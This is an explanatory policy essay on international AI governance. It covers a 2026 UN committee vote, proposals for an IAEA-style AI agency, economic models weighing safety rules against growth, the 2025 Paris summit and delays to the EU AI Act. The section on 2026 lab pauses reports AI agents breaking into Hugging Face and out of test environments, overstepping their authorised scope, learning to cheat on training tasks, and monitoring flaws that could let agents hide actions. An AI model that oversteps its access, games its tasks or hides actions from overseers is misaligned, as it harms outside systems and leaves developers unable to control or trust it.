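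UN members voted on AI again in November, when the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which drew on the UN's press release of 25 November. Russian reports give 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and Brazil, India and China voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The General Assembly was due to consider it in December.

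The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together on civilian AI and supports the scientific panel and the yearly Global Dialogue. It also opposes letting a few countries and companies monopolize AI and calls for wider access for developing countries, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The draft does not cover military uses.

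According to EconoTimes's summary of the debate, the United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the text departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks there had begun. Britain said the vote showed a lack of consensus, and Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural.

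The 57 votes against the draft do not show that those states oppose an international AI agency. Norway voted against it two months after its prime minister had launched the appeal for a new AI institution, and Canada had signed that appeal. Most of the European governments had supported the panel in February. They apparently objected more to this text, and perhaps to its sponsors, than to the UN. The 79 votes in favour do not show that states would accept such an agency either, because the resolution would not oblige any state to admit an inspector.

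A lack of funding also kept some countries from supporting the draft. Zambia abstained because no one had secured money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Global Dialogue. A government that can't afford to send a delegation to a yearly meeting will hardly be able to keep records of chips for an agency, so richer members would have to pay for that as well.

At the Security Council the day after the Bridgetown summit, Guterres kept pressing states to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The United States had already explained why it would not agree to them.

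### What the head of the IAEA thinks

Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, doubts that its model can be copied for AI. In a July interview, he said he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He thought it almost impossible to take in everything happening in Russia, China and the United States, let alone lump it together and pretend to govern it, according to РИА Новости's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). He preferred to set some common criteria and work directly with the leading companies to obtain certain minimum guarantees, and compared this to the way the IAEA works with Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company.

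At a debate in New York on 23 July, he said of an IAEA for AI that "the diffuse way in which models are developed makes that difficult," as quoted in Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race*. He wanted a collaborative platform where participants would define rules of behaviour together without stifling innovation, and with a human always in the loop.

Grossi was speaking as a candidate to succeed Guterres and needed to avoid a veto from the United States, Russia or China, which may have made him more cautious. His objection still deserves weight because he knows better than most what inspection requires. It applies well to open-weight models and small developers, but less well to frontier training, which takes place in a few very large buildings full of chips from a few suppliers. Brundage thinks computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, since the world has one TSMC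 and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. His comparison is a little unfair because the nuclear industry also has specialised suppliers, but on large-scale hardware his argument is stronger than Grossi's.

Another candidate for UN secretary-general, Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga, told AFP on 16 September that governments should regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). She thought this required an agreement between the United States and China. She also described herself as a very good friend of President Trump, who was calling the danger a hoax that week. On 15 September a third candidate, Olara Otunnu of Uganda, had proposed a special body to oversee the UN's own work on AI and perhaps create frameworks for safety and governance, according to TASS's *UN secretary-general candidate proposes creating special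 body on AI*.

### Starting with a few states

If universal agreement is out of reach, a few states could begin without it, and the nuclear record offers some encouragement. The Nuclear Suppliers Group started with seven countries in the mid-1970s and now has more than forty. Brazil and Argentina, which had both run secret enrichment programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 under which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear plants. The IAEA joined the arrangement afterwards.

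A small AI agency could be useful from its first day. Its members could agree on how to test a model for hacking skills, accept one another's results, and warn one another about incidents. They would need to act quickly. A Microsoft executive told the Security Council in November that the median time from the discovery of a security weakness to a working attack was under 24 hours, EconoTimes reported. Six governments with a common hotline could act within that time, but 193 could not be expected to. If the members included the countries that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them, they could also offer outsiders a strong reason to join.

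Waiting is also risky. The concentration of the chip industry gives a small group this leverage now, but on Ansari's pessimistic assumptions it will be gone by about 2032. Governments that spend those years seeking consensus may reach it only after they have lost their leverage.

The difficulty is which states would join. The United States and China did not sign the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, so an agency of its signatories would have few frontier developers to inspect. It could refuse market access to models that had not passed its tests, as Macron proposed, and this would be a serious threat to developers if the group included the European Union. But the companies could respond by withholding the models, and the rule wouldn't cover their internal use. An agency that included the United States but not China would have many developers to inspect, but China would see it as export policy,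 like Belfield's plan, and would have strong reason to build its own chips faster. In any case, the American government has said it doesn't want to join.

An agency made up only of willing states could therefore develop test methods and pass on warnings, which might make a larger agency easier to set up later. It could not stop a race between two countries outside it. The joint agency in South America worked because both rivals belonged, and they had prepared for six years before agreeing to regular inspections. From 1985, the two governments signed a series of joint declarations, and each president visited the other country's enrichment plant, which had been secret until recently.

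## Whether safety rules slow innovation

Many governments that resist binding AI rules expect safety to cost them growth. The trade-off is that a rule which lowers the chance of harm may also lower or delay useful output. Suppose that a rule cuts the yearly chance of some harm from p to p′, that the harm would cost H, and that the rule costs C a year in lost output. The rule is worth having if:

(p − p′) × H > C

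If a safety rule cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion harm from 3 to 2 per cent, it is worth up to $1 billion a year. Delaying a product usually costs much less than never releasing it. For a product worth $12 billion a year, a one-month delay costs about $1 billion once, while never releasing it costs $12 billion every year.

For AI, both sides of the inequality are hard to measure. Nobody has a good estimate of p, and much of the lost output would be products that were never built. Some rules also involve no trade-off between safety and output. Requiring a form that nobody reads reduces output without preventing harm, and a rule that prevents an expensive accident may increase a company's output.

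### Three claims about rules

Opponents of regulation often conflate three claims. The simplest is that rules raise costs. A researcher could test this by comparing what firms spend on compliance with what they would have spent on testing and security anyway, and by counting the products that were delayed or never released.

Another claim is that rules favour large incumbents, which can spread the cost of a legal department over more customers. The average cost to firms matters less for this claim than whether small or new firms close, or fail to raise money, more often than large ones after a rule takes effect.

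The claim that rules make a country lose to a rival needs the most evidence. Its proponents would have to show that the country's firms fell behind, that the rule caused it, and that the rival's firms did not have to obey the same rule.

A safety rule can raise costs without putting small or domestic developers at a disadvantage. For example, a mandatory $5 million safety test for every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would raise costs only for very large developers, so it would probably help small ones. If developers had to pass the test to sell in the country, foreign developers would pay for it too.

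The size of any loss to a rival also depends on whether a rule delays work or slows it permanently. If developers double their training compute every six months, a rule that delays every model by two months leaves a developer with about 79 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have used at any given date, and that share stays constant. If the rule instead lengthens the doubling time to seven months, the share falls to 55 per cent after three years and continues to fall.

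### What the EU's data protection law did

The best evidence on how digital rules affect innovation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU enacted in 2016 and applied from May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. By modelling the market with and without the law, they estimated that it cut both app use and consumer surplus (what an app is worth to its users beyond what they pay) by about a third in the long run.

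The lost third has to be weighed against what users gained. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* notes that European apps became less intrusive and that people could now have their data corrected or erased.

The estimate of app exits may also be too high. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group of comparable apps that the law did not affect, and that it probably overestimated the exits. If apps were disappearing from the store for other reasons at the same time, the estimate would count those exits as effects of the GDPR.

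*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared deals in European technology ventures with deals in the United States and the rest of the world. After the regulation took effect in May 2018, European ventures made fewer deals and raised less money relative to the others. The effect was strongest for newer ventures, ventures that relied on data, and those that sold to consumers. A report by Wagman and Jia for the research institute Data Catalyst put the fall at 26.1 per cent in monthly deals and 33.8 per cent in the average amount per deal, according to PR Newswire, which added that the long-run effect was unclear.

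The 36 per cent drop in European investment reported by the trade press was relative to investment elsewhere. MediaPost's *GDPR Chill* explained that European investment was roughly flat from 2017 to 2018 while investment elsewhere grew by about 50 per cent, which left Europe about a third lower by comparison.

Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, later found that American investors also led deals or invested alone less often after the GDPR. Europe may therefore have lost some of their help in choosing and organising deals, as well as some of their money.

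Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that a broad digital rule can raise costs and hurt young firms most. They only partly support the claim about rivals, because a short-run fall in investment does not show that Europe would otherwise have produced companies to match the American ones.

### How much of this applies to frontier models

Much of the evidence on the GDPR does not apply to safety rules for frontier AI. The GDPR restricted personal data, which many apps relied on to sell advertising, whereas a safety test takes no comparable input away from a frontier developer. The GDPR also covered huge numbers of small firms. An app that earns a few hundred euros a year does not justify a week of legal work, but a company that spends hundreds of millions on one model can pay for a lot of testing. Belfield estimates that a compute threshold would cover perhaps five to ten such companies.

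The GDPR findings apply better to the small firms that build products on top of these models, such as software for sorting job applications. The EU's AI Act puts many such products in a "high-risk" category with its own duties. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, or 5 to 9 per cent in total. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's figures replied that this estimate applied a worst-case overhead to firms and systems that would never face it. Both forecasts were made before the law was final, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties.

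The Act was also meant to help investment. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) lists legal clarity for businesses and investors among the Act's goals. This effect is plausible, since investors dislike legal uncertainty, but there seems to be no study yet that measures whether AI rules have raised or lowered investment.

Such a study would be difficult because one funding round could easily hide the effect of a law or be mistaken for it. According to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), very large deals make up about 73 per cent of the value of global AI investment. IT infrastructure appears to have received 65 per cent of European AI venture capital in 2025, but most of that comes from a single pairing of investor and country, and the share is 28 per cent for EU members alone.

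### When faster progress justifies slower adoption

Even with good figures for the cost of a rule, governments would still have to decide how cautious to be. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might prove very harmful.

The model economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden danger. If it does, a disaster happens at a random time and damages every sector that has switched. Some sectors can then return to the old technology, but others can't, as might happen to schools that learned too late that chatbots harmed their pupils. The damage grows with the technology's quality, because people can do more harm by misusing a more capable system.

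Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the new technology has a hidden danger. A sector should switch to it once the extra output exceeds the expected loss, which depends on the current chance of disaster, the chance that the sector can't switch back, and the damage that would follow. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first.

In their example, the new technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half of the sectors that have switched cannot go back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 per cent. Their formula then gives these results:

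| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of danger | Sectors that should have switched, at 2.6% growth | At 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

After the first couple of decades, the better technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage grows faster, and so much of its benefit lies in the distant future that a few years' delay hardly reduces the total benefit.

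That second reason is strong only because the 3.8 per cent growth rate is close to the model's 4 per cent annual discount rate. The result also reverses if the damage is small compared with the output, and faster growth then justifies faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that using a technology teaches society nothing more about its dangers, which seems wrong for AI, and their model includes no foreign rival. They call the work a first attempt and ask readers to interpret it with caution, so nobody should take the 40 or 60 years literally.

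The more durable result is that a company that pays for only part of the damage it may cause will adopt the technology too early, and may start in the wrong sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use more heavily where the damage companies don't pay for is larger, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until its risks are better known. This supports rules on use, like the AI Act's high-risk list, more than compute thresholds. They also note that if rules can prevent misuse, faster adoption can become the best policy, so a good safety rule might speed up adoption.

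### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) considers a harsher choice, in which AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but might kill everyone. He starts from the value Americans place on a year of their own lives, about $250,000. A person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

Suppose that each year of running the AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. The expected loss is 1 per cent of six years' consumption, or 6 per cent of a year's, and the gain is 10 per cent, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2 per cent, the loss is 12 per cent and society should not even start. (Jones says that he made both risks up.)

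As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more compared with what they consume. At a 1 per cent risk, they should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra income loses value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare. If γ is 2, extra income soon adds little. In that case, if welfare today is 6 on Jones's scale, doubling everyone's income would raise it to 6.5, and infinite income would raise it only to 7.

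Jones also works out a second version, in which all the risk comes at once, when society switches the AI on. The last three columns give the highest one-time risk worth taking for a given benefit:

| γ | Years to run the AI at 1% risk a year | Income multiplied by | Total risk taken | One-time risk, for 10% growth | For infinite income | For 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
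| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

(For the one-time risks in the first row he used 1.01 instead of 1.)

Two people who agree about the danger of AI can therefore disagree about whether to build it. Once γ reaches 2, higher incomes barely raise the acceptable risk, but longer lives raise it a lot, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way extra income does. Someone who expects AI to double life expectancy could reasonably accept a risk that would seem reckless to someone who expects only higher incomes.

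Jones leaves out safety research that would lower the risk, though he mentions that waiting for it may be best. His numbers allow a rough estimate of how much a year's wait must lower the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose an AI would bring 10 per cent growth at a one-time risk of 3 per cent, and the economy would grow at an ordinary 2 per cent during the wait. Waiting is then worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 2.9 per cent with γ at 2, or below about 2.3 per cent with γ at 1. On these assumptions a fairly small reduction in risk would justify a year's delay, but neither economic model can show whether a particular rule would achieve it.

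### What too little safety cost in 2026

Weak safety can also delay AI development. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the stricter security. It also estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored. The company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August and delayed parts of the development and release of its Astra model, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

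OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models in September, after a configuration error gave one of its research models limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was also shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

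The two pauses total 25 days, or about 7 per cent of a year, for the training they affected. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during the August pause.

Anthropic also paused some of its work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks on which a model trains) for several weeks. Some of the environments were still on hold at the end of August. In February, Anthropic had discarded three days of training because a model had learned to cheat on its tasks. By spring it was producing new environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent. It also moved around 150 product engineers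 to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

These are real losses of output, and better safety might have prevented some of them. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If so, the company could have avoided at least part of the delay by using them in its research as well. But this is OpenAI's own judgement. Neither company gave the cost in money, and both had a reason to make their sacrifices sound large.

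### Whether government rules would do better

An opponent of regulation can accept all of this and still object that the companies paused voluntarily. They acted within weeks, knew which systems had failed, and could restart work piece by piece as they made it safe. A regulator would have known less and probably moved more slowly. A law that only required tests before release would have missed these failures, which happened during internal training and evaluation. Nobody can observe how the same companies would have behaved under a stricter law, so the pauses are not evidence that one would have worked better.

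This is a good objection to badly designed rules, but a less convincing case for leaving the decision to the companies, since they bear only part of the damage and compete with one another. Anthropic had promised to stop training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that a developer who paused alone while others went ahead could leave the world less safe. In August, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry, which no company can set up by itself.

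Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the August pause as a good sign. She described pacing as companies taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) added that nothing guarantees they will take that long. OpenAI restarted its largest run in late August, after putting its new requirements in place, but had to stop again less than a month later.

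In October the outside evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research also reported weaknesses that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A company can invite such reviewers without any law, but a law could give them the right to return and check the fixes.

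## The Paris summit of 2025: American and European positions on regulation

At the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, governments argued openly about whether safety rules were too burdensome. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier and had immediately revoked an order that required American developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government. The first bans in the EU's AI Act had taken effect on 2 February. The American delegation argued against regulation. European leaders defended regulation in principle but promised to reduce it, and they announced very large investments.

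*AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), an analysis by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, called this a significant change from the earlier focus on safety. That is a fair description of the speeches, but it fits later European policy less well, because the EU delayed its rules for many AI products while keeping those for frontier models.

### Vance's case against regulation

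JD Vance, the American vice-president, spoke for about fifteen minutes. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (Vance 2025, *Remarks*). Near the end he acknowledged that not all safety concerns "go out the window", but he named no danger from AI systems themselves that governments should guard against.

He argued that restrictions on AI would unfairly benefit incumbents. When a very large company asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should ask whether the rule would help the public or the company. The question is reasonable, since OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023. But the claim is about competition, and it applies better to the GDPR than to a compute threshold. A licence requirement could still deter a newcomer from growing past the threshold.

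Vance also said that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He cited forecasts that the world would spend roughly $700 billion on AI in 2028, with over half probably going to the United States, and credited the American share to the country's open regulatory environment. The forecasts don't establish that regulation was the reason, because the United States also has the deepest capital markets, the largest cloud companies and the leading chip designers, and would have had them under stricter rules too. His warning about regulation does concern safety, because he treated precaution as the main threat to progress. Testing it would require naming a particular safety rule and estimating what it delays.

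Vance's complaints about Europe concerned speech and trade. He named two laws, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content. He objected that the Digital Services Act made American companies police supposed misinformation, and that the GDPR imposed endless compliance costs on small firms, leading some to block European users. He said the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. He never mentioned the AI Act. Neither law he named requires anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, so Europe could have relaxed both without weakening its rules on frontier safety. His demand that American AI be free from ideological bias was also about speech, and his example was image generators that had drawn George Washington as black.

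Vance also argued that partnership with authoritarian states is a risk. He said that some of these states had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, military intelligence and propaganda. He compared their cheap technology to subsidised cameras and 5G equipment, and warned that buying it meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". This is a security argument, and theft and misuse are real dangers, but it also promotes American products, because he had just said that his government wanted the world to treat American AI as the gold standard and American companies as preferred partners. He did not name China, but few listeners can have missed the reference. His warning may be the most awkward part of the speech for an agency on the model of the IAEA, which would need American and Chinese inspectors to work together.

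*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised the speech as a case for "permissionless innovation", in which developers may try things without asking first and the government steps in once it can show harm. Under a plan like Belfield's, a developer would instead have to show in advance that a large training run is acceptably safe. Permissionless innovation works well for mistakes that someone can correct afterwards, but no one can undo the release of a dangerous open-weight model.

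Vance said that the world needed international regulatory regimes that would foster AI rather than strangle it, and he invited other countries to follow the American example. The American position had hardened by September 2026, when the White House science adviser warned the Security Council against a drift towards global governance.

### What the Europeans wanted

Emmanuel Macron, the French president and the summit's host, spoke mainly about money on the first evening. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), he announced €109 billion of private investment in France over the coming years, much of it for data centres. He said that this matched recent American announcements relative to each country's size, probably referring to Stargate, the $500 billion project that OpenAI and its partners had announced in January.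 He was about right by population, since the French sum comes to roughly $1,650 per person and the American one to $1,470. Investors had promised both sums but had not yet spent most of the money.

Macron's main selling point was electricity, and he answered Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug". France gets most of its power from nuclear plants and had exported 90 terawatt-hours in the previous year, and officials had identified 35 sites for data centres. A data centre that draws one gigawatt continuously uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, so the exported power could have supplied about ten of them.

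Macron also promised simpler rules. France had rebuilt Notre-Dame cathedral within a fixed time by streamlining procedures and putting somebody in charge, and he wanted to take the same approach to data centres and market approvals for AI. He said Europe had to simplify and "synchronize with the rest of the world", and he urged European companies to buy European AI. Much of this was closer to Vance's position than the press suggested, since both men wanted quick permits, plentiful power and a strong home industry.

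Vance and Macron differed on what rules are for. Shortly after Vance's speech, Macron said "We need these rules for AI to move forward", according to Oman Observer's *AI development 'needs rules', says Macron* (2025). He argued that people will not adopt a technology they don't trust. (Vance had left by the time Macron gave his closing address, the German broadcaster DW reported.) Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reported that Macron called for a "framework of trust" to protect privacy and creativity, and the evening before he had mentioned copyright and children. These aims are worthwhile, but they mostly concern everyday uses of AI, not safety tests for frontier models.

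Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, defended the AI Act in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025). She described it as one set of safety rules for 450 million people in place of 27 national ones, and added that "safety is in the interest of business". On this view, regulation can lower costs because a company that sells across Europe has to study only one law. The argument assumes that all 27 countries would otherwise have their own AI laws, and the Act adds to the burden in any country that would have had none.

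Von der Leyen then promised to cut red tape and announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and the EU would add €50 billion. The plan set aside €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing sites where researchers and companies could train the biggest models together, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). She took CERN as her model for these sites. She rejected the idea that Europe had already lost the AI race, and thought it could lead in applying AI to industry. DW noted that she talked about innovation and investment more than regulation. Scott (2025), in *At Paris AI Summit, US, EU, Other Nations Lay Out Divergent Goals*, described her speech and Vance's as rival visions.

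Other European governments mostly agreed with the aims of the AI Act but wanted more time. Germany signed the summit statement and, with Finland, Slovenia and six others, founded a platform for AI in the public interest. In November 2025 it joined France in asking for a twelve-month delay to the Act's duties on high-risk uses. Sweden also signed in Paris, but in June 2025 its prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the EU's AI rules confusing and asked for a pause because the technical standards for companies to follow did not exist yet. A government could share this practical objection to the Act without agreeing with Vance about the Digital Services Act or safety.

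### What the summit statement left out

The document that governments signed in Paris is the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. It sets six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to narrow the digital divide
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without a concentrated market
- good effects on jobs
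- AI that is sustainable for people and the planet
- better coordination of international governance

The signatories also welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and planned a network to study AI's effects on work. A footnote limits the statement to civilian AI, as at earlier summits.

The English text of Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) deals with safety in one short paragraph. In it, governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They promised to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity and to continue work on transparency. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the statement, and the words "frontier" and "catastrophic" do not appear.

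| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation, loss of control | Help with chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Damage to information integrity |
| Promised work on safety | Shared evidence on risks; safety testing | Thresholds for severe risk | More work on transparency |
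| United States and United Kingdom | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| China | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |

The most serious omission from the Paris statement is probably the thresholds for severe risk. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU had agreed to work out when a model's abilities would pose a severe risk without mitigation, and to have proposals ready for discussion in Paris. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and no request for further work on them. An AI agency would need similar thresholds before it could find that a state had broken a rule.

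The statement did more for international institutions. Its signatories reaffirmed that they would start the UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel, and the General Assembly created both that August.

### Who signed

News reports counted between 58 and 61 signatories. The French text, Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, which makes 60. An English version from the same office lists Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia, so it names only 57 countries. It also adds 15 organisations, among them the UN, the OECD and the company Hugging Face. Some of the higher counts may reflect late additions. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the Élysée said more countries might sign in the hours after the summit.

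All 27 EU members signed the statement, making up nearly half of the signatory countries. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) shows that their delegations had all voted to endorse it by the evening of 6 February, five days before Vance spoke. The weak paragraph on safety was therefore probably not a concession to his speech, though the drafters may have softened it earlier to keep American support.

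Of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley declaration, 22 signed the Paris statement. The other six were the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The statement had support from several large powers, including China and India, but not from the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

### Why two governments refused

The United States never gave an official reason, and the Law Gazette, an English legal magazine, noted that it declined to do so. The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025) mentioned reports that the Americans had questioned the wording, which included "sustainable and inclusive AI". These reports are plausible, because the Trump administration disliked both words, but nobody confirmed them. Vance's speech is better evidence of what the administration wanted,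 although he did not discuss the statement in it.

In July 2025 a British minister wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the government had agreed with much of the statement (Twycross, 2025). It had refused to sign because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security". She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that Britain had followed the United States.

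Not everyone believed Britain's explanation for refusing to sign. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it difficult to see what in the statement the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. But Britain objected to what the statement left out, and it does omit national security almost entirely. The objection about governance is less convincing, because Britain had written the Bletchley declaration, which was no clearer about who should govern AI. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which was consistent with its official explanation and also closer to American preferences.

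If both governments meant what they said, Britain refused because the statement was too weak on security, while the United States probably thought it leaned too far towards regulation. A stronger text might have won British support but was unlikely to win American support. Britain was not in a strong position to make that complaint, though. Twycross wrote that the government intended to bring forward AI legislation, but its September 2026 update on AI policy still listed no bill on frontier models.

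### Whether Paris dropped safety

CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He thought that extremely capable systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and wanted governments to spend more time on the systems' security risks and effects on jobs. The Future of Life Institute, headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, went further and urged countries not to sign the summit's statement, which it considered vague and unambitious. The Trump administration, with which the institute usually disagreed, also opposed signing.

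Some critics of the summit were glad that it had moved on from safety. *Expert Comment*, a response by the University of Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, called the statement a "welcome shift away" from the AI safety agenda, but still considered Paris a missed opportunity for global governance. Many governments in poorer countries seem to hold roughly the same view, regretting the absence of common rules without thinking that the rules should focus on catastrophe.

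The hosts and their allies answered that earlier summits had already addressed safety. Von der Leyen said that those summits had laid the groundwork for safety and that this one was about action. France could point to the national institute for AI evaluation and security that it had set up at the end of January, and to the scientific report on AI risks that governments had commissioned at Bletchley and that Yoshua Bengio's team published shortly before the summit. Sixteen companies had also promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit.

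This answer is only partly convincing. Institutes and reports do continue regardless of what a summit statement says, but the groundwork was unfinished because the governments had not agreed on the thresholds they had promised nine months before. The critics were also roughly right about timing. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and into outside systems, which is close to the loss of control mentioned in the Bletchley declaration but left out of the Paris statement.

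### The AI Act after Paris

The day after the summit, the European Commission published a work programme that withdrew a proposed directive on liability for damage caused by AI. The Commission had prepared the programme before Vance spoke, and Mario Draghi had criticised the burden of digital rules in his September 2024 report on European competitiveness. American pressure probably strengthened a policy that many European governments already wanted.

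The larger change came through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That was six days before many of the duties it postponed would have started.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
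| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
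| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The maker of a high-risk product has to assess the risks, check the quality of the training data, keep logs, and design the product so that a person can overrule it. The amendment gives companies another 16 months to do this, or another 12 for regulated products. Kristersson's objection about missing standards was a good reason for some delay, since companies would otherwise have had to guess how to comply. But during those extra months, job applicants have less protection against software that rejects them unfairly.

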